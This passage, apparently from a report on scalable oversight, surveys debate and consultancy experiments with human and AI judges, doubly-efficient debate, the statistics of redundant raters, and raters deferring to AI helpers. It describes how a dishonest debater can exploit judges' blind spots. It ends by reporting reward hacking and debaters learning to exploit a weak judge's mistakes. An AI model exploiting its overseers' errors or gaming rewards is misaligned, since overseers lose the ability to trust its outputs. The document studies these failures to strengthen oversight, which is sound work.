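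The other tasks covered mathematics, logic and exam questions, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The researchers compared judging a debate with answering the question directly:

| Judge | Effect of debate with nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

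Even when nothing is hidden from a weaker judge, a stronger model may know more. It may remember more medicine, for example, and so bring facts to an exam question that the judge does not know. The case closest to equal knowledge is Gemini 1.5 Pro judging copies of itself, and there debate did harm. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge debates badly partly because they are mostly trained to answer questions directly.

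Debate looked better when a model could choose which answer to defend, as models normally do. Judges usually accepted a wrong answer chosen by a consultant, but were much more likely to reject one chosen by a debater when another model argued against it. They also rejected more right answers under debate. This is promising for lowering the false approval rate, but the judges were models, and the study does not report how many of the errors they would have recognised without help.

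*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments such as "mirror life". About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each human judge chose between the two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

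| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but did not improve after consultancy.

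People in both studies may have learned new facts from the debates. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the people were not experts in the topics, but the AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, since most of them did well before the debate. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, which counts against debate as a way to help raters who already have the knowledge. But these statements test what a judge remembers or believes, not whether the judge can find a flaw in a long document, and most of the AI judges had little room to improve.

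Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models try to settle their disagreement instead of trying to win. The models look for the "crux", the particular premise or step they disagree about, and either may change its answer. AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate. The questions were expert-level, so the models may have given the judges facts as well as narrowing the dispute. The method also assumes both models are honestly looking for the truth. If they agree on the wrong answer, a weak judge will probably accept it.

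### Reducing the judge's work to one step

In theory, debate could let a judge assess a very long output by checking almost none of it. This is the aim of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

In a simple version of the idea, one model writes out every step of a calculation. Its opponent goes through the steps and names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If that step is wrong, the judge rejects the calculation. If it is right, the judge approves the whole calculation, because an opponent trying to win would have named a wrong step if it had found one.

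For an argument of 10,000 steps, this reduces the judge's work from about a month to a minute. In the lease example, the opponent would name clauses 4 and 19, and the judge would compare one pair of clauses instead of 300.

"Doubly efficient" means that the method limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. In earlier theory, the honest debater might have needed computation that grew exponentially with the problem's size. In the newer protocols, the computation grows only as fast as a fixed power of that size, and the honest debater can still win against an opponent with far more computing power.

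The idea works well when the judge knows as much as the model, because the judge already has the facts to settle the disputed step. But the opponent must be able to find the wrong step, and neither side can do that with an obfuscated argument. The same three researchers proposed another protocol in 2025 to deal with such arguments.

The judge also has to assess the disputed step correctly. If judges tend to misjudge a certain kind of step, a dishonest opponent can win by attacking a correct step of that kind. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who warn of this and suggest that a varied panel of judges might reduce the risk.

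### What extra raters add

Suppose each rater misses a flaw 60% of the time, and the developer rejects an output if any rater objects. With three independent raters, the flaw gets through only if all three miss it, which happens $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of the time. If the raters all have the same documents, the second and third help by adding chances to notice the flaw, not by adding facts.

Shared habits make extra raters less useful. Suppose half of all flaws are near the start of a document, where raters miss 30% of them, and half are near the end, where raters miss 90%. Each rater still misses 60% overall, but the chance that all three miss a flaw is

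$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.9^3}{2} = 37.8\%$$

If every rater skips exactly the same pages and misses exactly the same flaws, extra raters do not help at all.

| Raters | All miss, if independent | All miss, if late flaws are harder | All miss, if habits are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17.4% | 60% |

With ten raters in the middle case, almost every missed flaw is near the end of a document. Having some raters start from the last page might therefore help more than hiring more raters to read in the usual order.

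Rejecting an output whenever anyone objects also causes more false alarms. If each rater wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs, three independent raters together reject 27%. A majority vote would reduce false alarms to 2.8%, but it would approve 64.8% of flawed outputs, which is worse than a single rater. When raters have the knowledge, the developer can instead show each objection to the other raters before they vote. By definition, they will recognize a flaw they overlooked once someone points it out, and they should be able to dismiss many mistaken objections.

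Real raters make many of the same errors. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, about five or six people judged each sentence, and a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters had each had a 75.1% chance of judging any sentence correctly, independently of the others, a majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, so some sentences were evidently hard for nearly everyone.

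Individual human judges in Carro and colleagues' study averaged 61.3% accuracy. Voting after a debate was not much better, at 62.5%, or 65.3% when confident votes were given more weight. Discussing the question as a group did not help further.

Enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference either. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to spread the majority's view whether or not it was right. In panels of three, 25.8% of judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer, while only 17.7% of those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the benefit.

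### When raters defer to the helper

Automation bias can lead raters to save effort by trusting an assistant. Raters may also show confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. Once an assistant has persuaded them of an answer, they may read the evidence as support for it.

In an early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer exam questions and time-limited questions about stories with help from a language model that made mistakes. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. The improvement on the story questions is better evidence that help can make up for a lack of time, because on the exam questions the model could also supply facts people didn't know.

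Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam results and found a less impressive explanation for them. People who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They could have scored higher than both the model and unaided people by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they did not. This does not explain the result on the stories.

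Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 71% of the time after consulting it, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Showing them arguments for both possible answers did not improve their accuracy overall, though it helped when the model was wrong.

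In a second experiment, 106 people read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were told that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, again no better than accepting all of the model's answers. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

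These participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers, so trusting the model was often reasonable. Raters with the relevant knowledge have less reason to defer to it, but deferring is still less work than checking. A developer can make raters less likely to defer by having them give their own verdict before they see the assistant's verdict, or by showing them which passage to read without telling them what to conclude.

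### Why the remedies are within reach

Raters who already have the knowledge do not have to trust the model that helps them. If its objection depends on comparing clause 4 with clause 19, the rater can check it by reading both. If the objection depends on a claim that the city has just passed a new tenancy law, the rater has to believe the claim or find another source. So even an unreliable model can help a rater who has the facts, as long as the rater checks its objections.

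Such help can also take no extra time. A rater with ten minutes for the 40-claim report can check six claims. If one claim is false and the rater chooses which to check at random, they catch it 15% of the time. If a model instead lists six doubtful claims, and the list includes the false one 60% of the time, the rater can catch it 60% of the time by checking those six. The five or six false alarms in each list add no work, because the rater would have spent those minutes checking claims anyway.

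A rater who checks only the listed claims will never catch a flaw that the model overlooks, and training on these ratings could then favour those flaws. Saving one or two checks for claims outside the list would leave some chance of finding these flaws.

It is less certain that better ratings lead to better models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that they do, because training separate models with and without critiques would have been too expensive. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments from 2026 that begin to test this assumption. In one, training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model finds ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. In the other, debate training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics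 problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
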